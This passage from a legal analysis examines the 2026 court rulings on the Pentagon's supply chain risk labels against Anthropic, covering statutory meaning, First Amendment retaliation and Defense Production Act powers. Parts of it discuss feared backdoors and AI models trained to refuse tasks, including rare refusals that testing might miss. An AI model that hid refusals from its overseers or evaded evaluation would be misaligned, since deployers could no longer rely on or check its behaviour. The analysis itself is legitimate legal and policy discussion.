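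The Pentagon also conceded that it had made procedural errors. American courts often overlook procedural errors that made no difference to the outcome ("harmless errors"), but Lin held that these were not harmless. By her account, the Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation Hegseth signed relied on an analysis from the chief information officer and attached a memorandum by Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Also, neither Michael's memorandum nor the letters to Congress described any less intrusive measure the Pentagon had considered. Either step could plausibly have changed the result, since an intelligence assessment might have tested whether Anthropic could really interfere with Claude, and a comparison of alternatives might have led the Pentagon simply to end the contract.

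Lin's third objection was to the evidence. Michael's memorandum, written after the February directives, contained the government's entire rationale. Besides complaining about the negotiations, Michael claimed that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (hidden means of access or control). Lin found nothing in the record that described, even in outline, how Anthropic could access or disable a model the Pentagon was using.

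By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned its theory of backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black box model, meaning one whose inner workings users cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. The main evidence was the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press, which led Lin to hold separately that the label was unconstitutional retaliation. The government also cited a leaked memorandum in which Amodei attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI, but the article that published it was dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth made his determination, and nothing suggested that he had known of the memorandum before then.

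Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Michael called the risk "fully mature" in his memorandum, yet two days later he was still trying to close a contract with Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and several agencies began working with the company on it. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency had started deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems. An agency could reasonably use a model to look for software flaws while refusing to put it in a weapon, but the government submitted no evidence to explain why the agency's reported use differed from the Pentagon's order.

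In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute criticised Lin's ruling. The institute filed the only brief by an outside group supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer agreed that national security cannot end judicial review, but argued that Lin had discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on. That is a serious argument for refusing to use Claude, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was an adversary under Section 3252.

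### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

On 25 September Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Section 4713 label. Their central holding concerned the word "manipulate", which appears twice in the definition. A person poses a risk if he may "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "otherwise manipulate" how it functions. Anthropic designs and trains Claude to decline certain tasks. In the majority's view, Anthropic met both parts of the definition because training alters the model's design and the refusals change what the model does for its user.

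Anthropic replied that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. The list includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so the company argued that Congress was describing people with bad motives. Katsas rejected this because "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. An engineer can manipulate a valve without deceiving anyone. He held that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState quotes the opinion, but thought them irrelevant. Katsas called it a "certainty", rather than a risk, that Anthropic would manipulate how Claude works.

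The text also supports this reading in other ways. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, when it could have put the word before the whole list. It also used "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary", a change that would have little effect if a court required malice under both statutes.

The majority then held that Hegseth had "ample support" for his finding. Katsas gave three reasons in his introduction: Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce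 contractual restrictions through model training". He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

The majority relied heavily on the possibility that Anthropic would train its models to refuse the two uses it restricted, because a contract term alone does not manipulate a product. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a use restriction by itself is a supply chain risk. But AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so a developer that also insists on a contractual restriction would find it hard to distinguish its case from Anthropic's.

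The court also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the label branded it a threat to national security, which an ordinary contract termination would not have done. Katsas was sceptical, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. He added that the Pentagon would have caused the same stigma if it had ended the contract and cited its security concerns. The valuation is weak evidence, because investors were pricing the company's whole business and may have given the label little weight or expected the courts to overturn it.

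The other part of the court's reasoning is stronger. The court accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. The Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through other companies, so ending Anthropic's own contracts would have left the model in their products. The Pentagon could still have told those companies to remove Claude from weapons and keep it for office work, but that would have required the review Hegseth wanted to avoid.

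Hegseth had also invoked the urgency exception, which let him act before hearing from Anthropic. The court rejected the company's due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The urgency is harder to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon gave its components to remove Claude. But removing a model from military systems takes time even when the danger is real, and a customer may have good reason to stop installing more of a tool it cannot immediately replace.

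### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the same definition did not cover Anthropic. (The Clearinghouse's summary of Anthropic's case appears to reverse her position, saying she argued that the company did fall within the definition.) She relied on a principle that courts often use for lists, under which a general phrase at the end takes its meaning from the specific items before it. If a park bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles", a court would probably still allow a child's tricycle. By the same reasoning, Henderson would limit "otherwise manipulate" to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view, the majority had in effect ignored the statute's references to hostile and deceptive conduct.

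She had been blunter at oral argument in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as calling the label "a spectacular overreach" and saying she saw no evidence of malice, though Michael had tried to show some in his memorandum.

She also wrote in her dissent that a future secretary could use the power against a contractor with a lawful restriction that the Pentagon dislikes. The contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or, as MeriTalk quotes her, "risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe that Congress intended this when it passed a law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

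Other critics have extended the point beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a subscription software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so has the capability to "deny" the government access. A company that can send out updates may likewise be able to "manipulate" its application. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), and added in the title that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors.

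These examples fit the majority's definition, but before excluding a company, the agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. A secretary who excluded an accounting firm because it suspends unpaid subscriptions would struggle to explain why that was necessary. How much this protects suppliers depends on how closely judges examine the finding, and the D.C. Circuit did not examine Hegseth's very closely. The majority's definition covers most technology suppliers, so most of their protection must come from these two findings.

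Henderson's interpretation also has a drawback. If a supplier hid a shut-off in a radar because it sincerely opposed a war, the government could still exclude the supplier under her reading, because the act is deceptive. But if the supplier openly announced that its radar would stop working during certain operations, the government could not exclude it, however dangerous the radar was. The government could decline to buy the radar, but might have trouble keeping it out of products built by other firms. The majority's reading easily covers the announced shut-off, but it also covers a supplier whose product works as described and whose customer simply wants different terms.

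### Could Anthropic interfere with a deployed model?

The Pentagon originally feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. A government lawyer repeated the fear that the company would manipulate the software, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it lacks the access to disable or change a model already installed on Pentagon systems weighs heavily against this fear for such models. By the time of the D.C. Circuit's decision, the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

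Michael's worry about drift has the same problem, because a deployed model does not change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the D.C. Circuit also relied on the possibility of updates. But Anthropic can update Claude only by supplying a replacement. According to Anthropic's evidence in the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operational use. If the Pentagon distrusted a new version, it could keep running the old one, although that model would become outdated over several years.

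Before delivery, Anthropic can train a model to refuse a task, and it routinely does. Katsas cited Claude's refusals to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and its "constitution", the set of principles Anthropic trains it to follow. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Those values also underlie Anthropic's restriction on surveillance. A model trained on them might refuse a surveillance task even if Anthropic had dropped the restriction from its contract, so the Pentagon had some reason for concern.

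The evidence that this had happened in military use is much weaker. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, and the complaint about the overseas operation concerned an executive's remark rather than a refusal by Claude. Anthropic also declared that, outside the contract talks, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government was best placed to contradict it.

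Testing reduces the danger of trained refusals but cannot remove it. Evaluators give a model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. The Pentagon does this without Anthropic's supervision, so the company could not easily hide an ordinary refusal. Refusals in rare situations are harder to find. Suppose Claude helps an air-defence system distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones. Evaluators might simulate thousands of attacks and still miss the one in which the model hesitates, perhaps a hijacked airliner over a city. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

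Testing does leave a risk, but the same is true of every large language model the Pentagon might buy instead. Signing an any-lawful-use clause would not have changed Anthropic's existing model, though it might have made the company more willing to retrain the model when it refused a Pentagon request. A supplier that openly objects to a use may well be less eager to help with it, and the Pentagon could sensibly take that into account. But this argument is about Anthropic's attitude, and it is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the supplier's motives don't matter. The definition covers AI developers in general because of what they do to their models, and the reason for excluding Anthropic in particular still depends on whether the Pentagon could trust it.

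### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes do not conflict. Katsas distinguished Section 3252 because "adversary" and "subvert" more clearly imply hostile intent, and he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such intent in Anthropic. Lin did not decide what "any person" or "manipulate" means in Section 4713. A judge could agree with both and conclude that Congress gave agencies a narrow power in 2010 and a broad one in 2018. Henderson would read the two definitions more alike, requiring subversion or deception under the newer law as well.

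The different definitions also explain part of the disagreement about evidence. Lin needed some sign that Anthropic was hostile and would subvert a military system, and Michael's memorandum contained little evidence of that beyond the company's statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit only needed to find that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, which the company admits, and that the Pentagon had reason to worry about the result.

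The courts are harder to reconcile on less intrusive measures. Both statutes require the secretary to find that none are reasonably available, and Hegseth made both findings on the same day. Both courts had Michael's memorandum. Lin observed that nothing in her record addressed which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a clean break was reasonable because reviewing each system would have been slow and costly. The difference may be that Lin looked for evidence that officials had compared the options, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether a reasonable official could have rejected them. Under the more lenient approach, an agency can satisfy the requirement with little written analysis.

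In practice, the split between the two courts favours the government more than it might seem to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government "only had to win once" to create problems for businesses that depend on Anthropic. For a domestic supplier with openly stated restrictions, Section 4713 gives the Pentagon nearly all the power that Section 3252 does, covers more systems and does not require proof of hostility. Unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court narrows the word "manipulate", a future secretary would have little reason to use Section 3252. Lin's ruling would still limit the secretary's power beyond the department's own purchases, because neither label authorises a ban on a contractor's private business with the supplier.

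## Was the label a procurement decision or a punishment for speech?

Lin and Katsas could agree about Anthropic's motives, because the two supply chain statutes treat a supplier's motives differently, but they disagreed about Hegseth's. Anthropic argued in both courts that he had labelled the company a supply chain risk to punish it for speaking publicly, which would be unconstitutional even if it met the definition of one. Lin accepted this retaliation claim in August. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in September, although the events were largely the same and the court had the same memorandum from Michael.

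### The retaliation test

Federal courts in California require a plaintiff to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded with an action that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the plaintiff shows all this, the government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

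The Supreme Court set out that last step in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Court didn't want him to lose his job over the radio call, but it also didn't want the call to protect him if he would have lost the job over the gestures anyway, so it gave the board a chance to prove that it would have let him go without the call. Anthropic's case has the same structure, with a refused contract term in place of the gestures.

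The D.C. Circuit words the test a little differently, requiring a "materially adverse action" and proof that the speech caused it. The two courts agreed on whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and whether the government had seriously harmed it.

### How Lin applied it

Anthropic's speech included Amodei's January essay, his February interview with the *New York Times* and his public statement of 26 February. The government told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that none of this counted, because it was tied to a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, relying partly on *Janus* (2018), a case about compulsory union fees. The Supreme Court held in that case that a union bargaining with a government over pay and benefits can be speaking on matters of great public concern. By the same reasoning, limits on military AI would seem to be a public matter too.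 Katsas agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, as quoted by the law professor Eugene Volokh in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026).

In the California case, the government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic estimated that they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit had seemed more doubtful in April, when it refused to suspend the label and said Anthropic had not shown that the label was chilling its speech while the case ran, as Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. But the court was ruling on whether Anthropic needed emergency relief, and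 the company had kept speaking. A retaliation claim depends on whether the measures would silence an ordinary speaker, so a speaker who was not silenced can still win.

The motive was disputed. Lin began with the posts of 27 February, in which Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. The posts also came a day after Amodei's public statement. She thought officials had little reason to announce the measures on social media before the formal process had begun, unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

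Her reading of "strong-arm" is debatable. In the same sentence, Trump went on to complain that Anthropic wanted to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which is about the contract. Michael's memorandum is better evidence for her, since Hegseth's formal label rested on it. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin went further and called Anthropic's public stance the principal reason for the escalation. The memorandum supports that less clearly, because Michael listed the contract terms and the alleged approval role first. But the test requires only that speech was a substantial motive, so Anthropic did not need to prove that it was the main one.

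The government then had to prove that it would have labelled a company that refused without speaking publicly. Its lawyers asserted that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk", but Lin found that they had not proved it. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for as long as it had used Claude, and the record showed no official doubting Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute reached the press. The government had also said in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause on 27 February would not have prevented the label. The filing is weak evidence of that, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the label by accepting the clause, and a lawyer's later account of the risk does not show that he would have labelled the company anyway.

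Michael's email of 4 March gives some support to each side. He told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the label, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. Lin answered that Michael was negotiating by email while Hegseth threatened the company and then punished it in public. She thought the Pentagon might well have signed a deal quietly after making an example of Anthropic.

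The label may instead have been leverage to get the clause, which arguably fits the email better. Hegseth's ultimatum is consistent with this, since he tied the threat to a deadline for signing. If the label was leverage, Lin was right to doubt the security rationale, and the D.C. Circuit was right that the refusal caused the label. Using a security label as a bargaining tool may well be an abuse of the procurement statutes, but it fits a claim of retaliation against speech less well.

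### Why the D.C. Circuit blamed the refusal

The government argued that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, which is conduct rather than speech, and that discussing a commercial dispute with newspapers does not make it a constitutional one. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalized, and that the measures came only after the company refused the clause. Its lawyers added that a dispute over a "single contract" is not a matter of public concern. According to Parloff, the government also said it applied the Section 3252 label because it distrusted the company and because Anthropic's products might contain undisclosed guardrails.

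Katsas accepted the core of this argument as it applied to the Section 4713 label, finding "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The company had described safety restrictions as central to its mission since its founding, he wrote, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and sought to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay, and acted only after the talks had broken down and Amodei had refused Hegseth's final demand.

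Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He also thought the post was mainly about the contract, because in it Hegseth called Anthropic's behaviour a case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and again demanded access for every lawful purpose.

This timeline makes it unlikely that Anthropic's general advocacy alone provoked the label, because the Pentagon had tolerated it for so long. In the introduction to Anthropic v. Department of War, Katsas described the speech at issue as this kind of advocacy, support for "greater governmental regulation of AI technology". But Lin was mostly concerned with later and more pointed speech, Amodei's public criticism in early 2026 of the Pentagon's position. The Pentagon's behavior in 2025 is weak evidence of how it reacted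 to that criticism.

The judges classified Amodei's statement of 26 February differently. Katsas called it a "final, public refusal" of the term, so he saw the next day's posts as a response to the refusal. Lin called it a post criticising the government's position, so the next day's posts looked to her like retaliation. The statement was both, so the timing of the posts doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted them.

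Michael's memorandum might help show whether the label punished speech, because he complained about the terms and about the press separately. In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas answers Anthropic's argument from Hegseth's post but doesn't discuss Michael's complaint about the press. This omission is the main weakness in his reasoning on causation. A secretary who adopts a memorandum containing one bad reason may still have acted for a good one, but under *Mt. Healthy* the government would have to prove this. Katsas didn't require that proof because he found no causal connection at all.

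The government can reasonably reply about the memorandum that officials may sometimes use speech as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. If a radar supplier told a newspaper that its equipment would never serve in a war it opposed, the Pentagon could sensibly take this as a sign of what the supplier might do. Michael could say he used Anthropic's press statements the same way, to judge whether he could trust the company. Lin objected that nobody had explained the inference. Amodei had said publicly that some uses of AI were unsafe or undemocratic and that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It isn't clear why these statements would make secret sabotage more likely.

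The D.C. Circuit nevertheless said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to the Associated Press. The remark makes sense as a comment on Anthropic's motives. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an article by the law firm Steptoe, attributes it to the different roles a supplier's motive plays in the two statutes.

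The two courts' views of Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. He made both determinations on 3 March, and it would be odd if he had made one to punish speech and the other only because of a refused term. The best explanation is that the courts were reviewing different sets of actions. Lin considered the Section 3252 label together with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, and the government's lawyer agreed that she should view them as a whole. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like what a dissatisfied customer would do.

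Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the label, so she did not rule on the First Amendment claim. Only two appellate judges have therefore accepted the government's account of its motive. On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

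### When the government is the customer

A government has more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the public's. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper that criticised how it raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools, and sided with the teacher. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this balancing to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him too, although the county could still win if it had good enough reasons.

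*Umbehr* rules out the broadest version of the government's position. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Under *Umbehr*, it almost certainly would.

Lin held that the more lenient *Pickering* balance didn't apply to Anthropic because the government had not acted as a customer. A customer might end a contract or decline to sign a new one, but Trump and Hegseth had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. Lin also thought they wanted to make a public example of the company. The government's lawyer conceded that measures beyond maintaining or ending contracts fall outside *Pickering*.

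According to Lin, Anthropic would have won under the balance anyway, because the ban covered agencies with no national security role and so went far beyond any risk to military systems. She considered the case different from a 2026 one in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, rejected a union's retaliation claim against an executive order. The hostile remarks in the union's case were in a sheet of talking points that accompanied the order, while Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the directives themselves.

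These arguments are weaker against the Section 4713 label alone. Excluding a supplier from Pentagon work is close to ordinary contracting, so a court might well apply the balancing test. The label also lacks most of the excessive breadth that Lin objected to.

Hegseth's boycott also raises the problem of officials applying pressure through business relationships. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy, partly by hinting that she would be lenient about their other violations. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Lin cited the case because the Court had refused to treat pressure on "business practices and relationships" as unrelated to speech.

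Hegseth's order was similar in that he used his power over defence contractors to cut off a company they dealt with. Contractors that wanted to keep their Pentagon work had an obvious reason to obey, even though the government later conceded that he had no authority for the order. But *Vullo* helps Anthropic only if Hegseth was targeting its speech. If he wanted contractors to drop Anthropic because it had refused the clause, the boycott still exceeded his powers but was not censorship.

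Free speech organisations backed Anthropic in both courts. The libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association were among the groups behind the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology* (2026) asked for permission to support Anthropic's request for preliminary relief. These organisations often disagree about how far government should regulate technology companies, so their agreement suggests that the speech concern has wide appeal. However, it is not evidence of why Hegseth acted, the point on which Anthropic lost.

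### Are the restrictions themselves speech?

Lin held that telling the Pentagon about the two restrictions and the reasons for them was speech, whether Anthropic did so privately or publicly. She did not hold that the restrictions themselves were protected speech. That would have made Anthropic's case simpler, because punishing its refusal to drop them would then be punishing speech. She also did not decide Anthropic's separate claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

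The closest Supreme Court precedent is probably *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), and it doesn't help Anthropic. Law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the military's exclusion of openly gay people. The Court unanimously held that this conduct was not inherently expressive, because an observer would not understand the protest unless the school explained it. Similarly, someone who knew only that Anthropic had turned down an any-lawful-use clause might suppose that it wanted more money.

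A refusal trained into the model is easier to defend as expression, because Claude declines in words and Anthropic deliberately shapes its responses. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". That description might help a developer argue that its model expresses the company's values, but it would also help the government under Section 4713, because the D.C. Circuit counts such shaping as manipulation.

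### What notice did the Pentagon owe?

Anthropic also claimed it was denied due process, the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a hearing before the government takes away a protected interest. A company has no general right to a government contract, so Lin relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which applies when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the idea to a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol.

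The D.C. Circuit had applied the doctrine nine days before Lin's ruling, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", which hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. The court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before it was listed. Lin saw no principled difference between that listing and the Section 3252 label on Anthropic, an American company with a large federal business.

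She thought that at an earlier hearing Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's main fear, which was that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael's own declarations support her view. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from model updates.

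Lin also found no urgency. The government can act before giving notice when a warning would defeat the purpose, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon controlled when it installed each new Claude model, so Anthropic could not have slipped in a harmful update while preparing its reply. The government also had not shown that it needed secrecy, since it filed the entire administrative record publicly. Anthropic knew in February that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 label only after it sued.

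The D.C. Circuit was applying Section 4713, which has its own urgency exception. An agency that uses the exception must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards, and Katsas held that the Pentagon had done enough to meet this requirement. On 4 June, three months after the label took effect, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the Clearinghouse's docket for the case.

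In April, the same three judges had listed urgency among the "novel and difficult questions" in the case, in an order that Reason (2026) reproduces. They also refused to suspend the label, partly because they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A court that sees the case this way will more readily accept a hearing after the exclusion.

The Hesai decision leaves open which court was right about Anthropic, because it allows the government to skip prior notice if it shows a "particularized need" for urgency. Lin looked for that showing and found only a general appeal to national security. It is also unclear how much the missing hearing mattered. Earlier notice would probably have removed the shut-off theory from the Pentagon's reasons. But the Pentagon evidently kept the Section 4713 label after Anthropic responded, so an earlier hearing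 might only have produced a better-reasoned label.

### Refusing quietly, refusing publicly and criticising

Suppose three developers sell AI to the Pentagon. The first refuses a clause allowing any lawful use and tells nobody else. The second refuses and publishes its reasons. The third signs but publishes an essay attacking the Pentagon's plans for AI surveillance. Under either ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying from the two that refused. Their protection against a supply chain label depends on which statute the Pentagon uses.

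| | Section 3252, under Lin's ruling | Section 4713, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal | The statute protects the developer, because openly holding out for a contract term is not sabotage or subversion | Little protection if the developer also trains restrictions into its model |
| Public refusal | The statute protects it, and so does the First Amendment if publicity was a substantial motive and the government cannot show it would have acted anyway | Little protection if the refusal caused the label, even if the developer also spoke publicly |
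| Public criticism alone | Both the statute and the First Amendment protect it | The First Amendment protects it if the developer can prove that the criticism caused the label |

Under Lin's approach, a developer that publishes its reasons for refusing gains a constitutional claim that a silent developer mostly lacks. The government could fairly object that this rewards publicity. *Mt. Healthy* limits that advantage, because an agency may still label an outspoken developer if it would have done so had the developer stayed silent. To prove that, the agency would want records of its security concerns from before the publicity, and the Pentagon had none.

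Even the developer that signs and criticises, which looks safest, could struggle in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that reviews Section 4713 labels. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so a secretary angered by an essay could cite those refusals as the reason for a label. The developer would then have to prove that the essay was the real cause, and the court gives little weight to angry posts. The developer would probably need evidence like Michael's memorandum, but officials have good reason to avoid writing such memoranda after Lin's ruling.

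## Can a government order a developer to remove a safeguard?

A developer can keep its safeguards under a contract condition or a supply chain risk label by giving up business, but a direct order removes that option. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order under the Defense Production Act. According to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), the Pentagon did not invoke the Act, so no court has decided whether the order would have been lawful.

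It was never quite clear what the order would have required. Officials threatened to use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), while Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026) described a threat to force Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards. The Act gives the government a much stronger basis for demanding new contract terms than for demanding retraining.

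### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. Its main power of compulsion is in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require that contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. To secure that priority, he may also require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. The power excludes employment contracts, so the government could compel a company but not an individual engineer.

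Agencies use this power through "rated orders", which are purchase orders marked with a priority rating. A factory that receives a rated order for brake parts has to fill it first, even if that delays other customers' orders. A supplier that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk a year in prison.

The same provision contains a broader power, to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used it in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. It has barely used it since, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Commerce Department's regulations reserve allocation for shortages that rated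 orders cannot fix, or for cases in which rated orders would badly disrupt civilian supply. That fits the dispute with Anthropic poorly, because although computing power can run short, the Pentagon's complaint was about the terms on which it got Claude.

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a further limit, which is that the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. The statute requires this finding only for controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so the limit probably wouldn't protect a single developer that received an order for its own product.

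### Delivering Claude on its existing terms

The government could most easily defend an order for the existing model on the existing terms. Rozenshtein regards the government's power to have its orders filled before other customers' as well established, and says that agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. Anthropic would then have to process the Pentagon's Claude requests first whenever it was short of computing capacity.

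Such an order could also stop Anthropic from leaving. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, but a supplier under a rated order is not free to stop supplying a buyer that accepts its normal terms. This version of the order was no use to Hegseth, however, because the Pentagon already had Claude under the two restrictions.

### Delivering it without the contract limits

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth most likely wanted the same model without the usage policy. Whether the Act lets the government require that depends on whether Claude without the policy is the same product. The government would say it is, since the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms of use differ. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them.

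The rules on rated orders give Anthropic some support. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. The supplier must not discriminate among its customers, so Anthropic would have to show that it holds others to similar limits. It gave the Pentagon a looser policy than it gave the public, which should help. However, both grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department could override them, and its secretary serves the same president as Hegseth.

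The government could use the allocation power instead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must comply with every allocation order and may not respond by raising its prices or imposing less favourable terms than it used before the order. That rule doesn't cancel an existing restriction, but the order itself might, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government. That seems right as a reading of the statute, though Commerce would have to explain why it was using a power meant for shortages to settle a dispute over terms.

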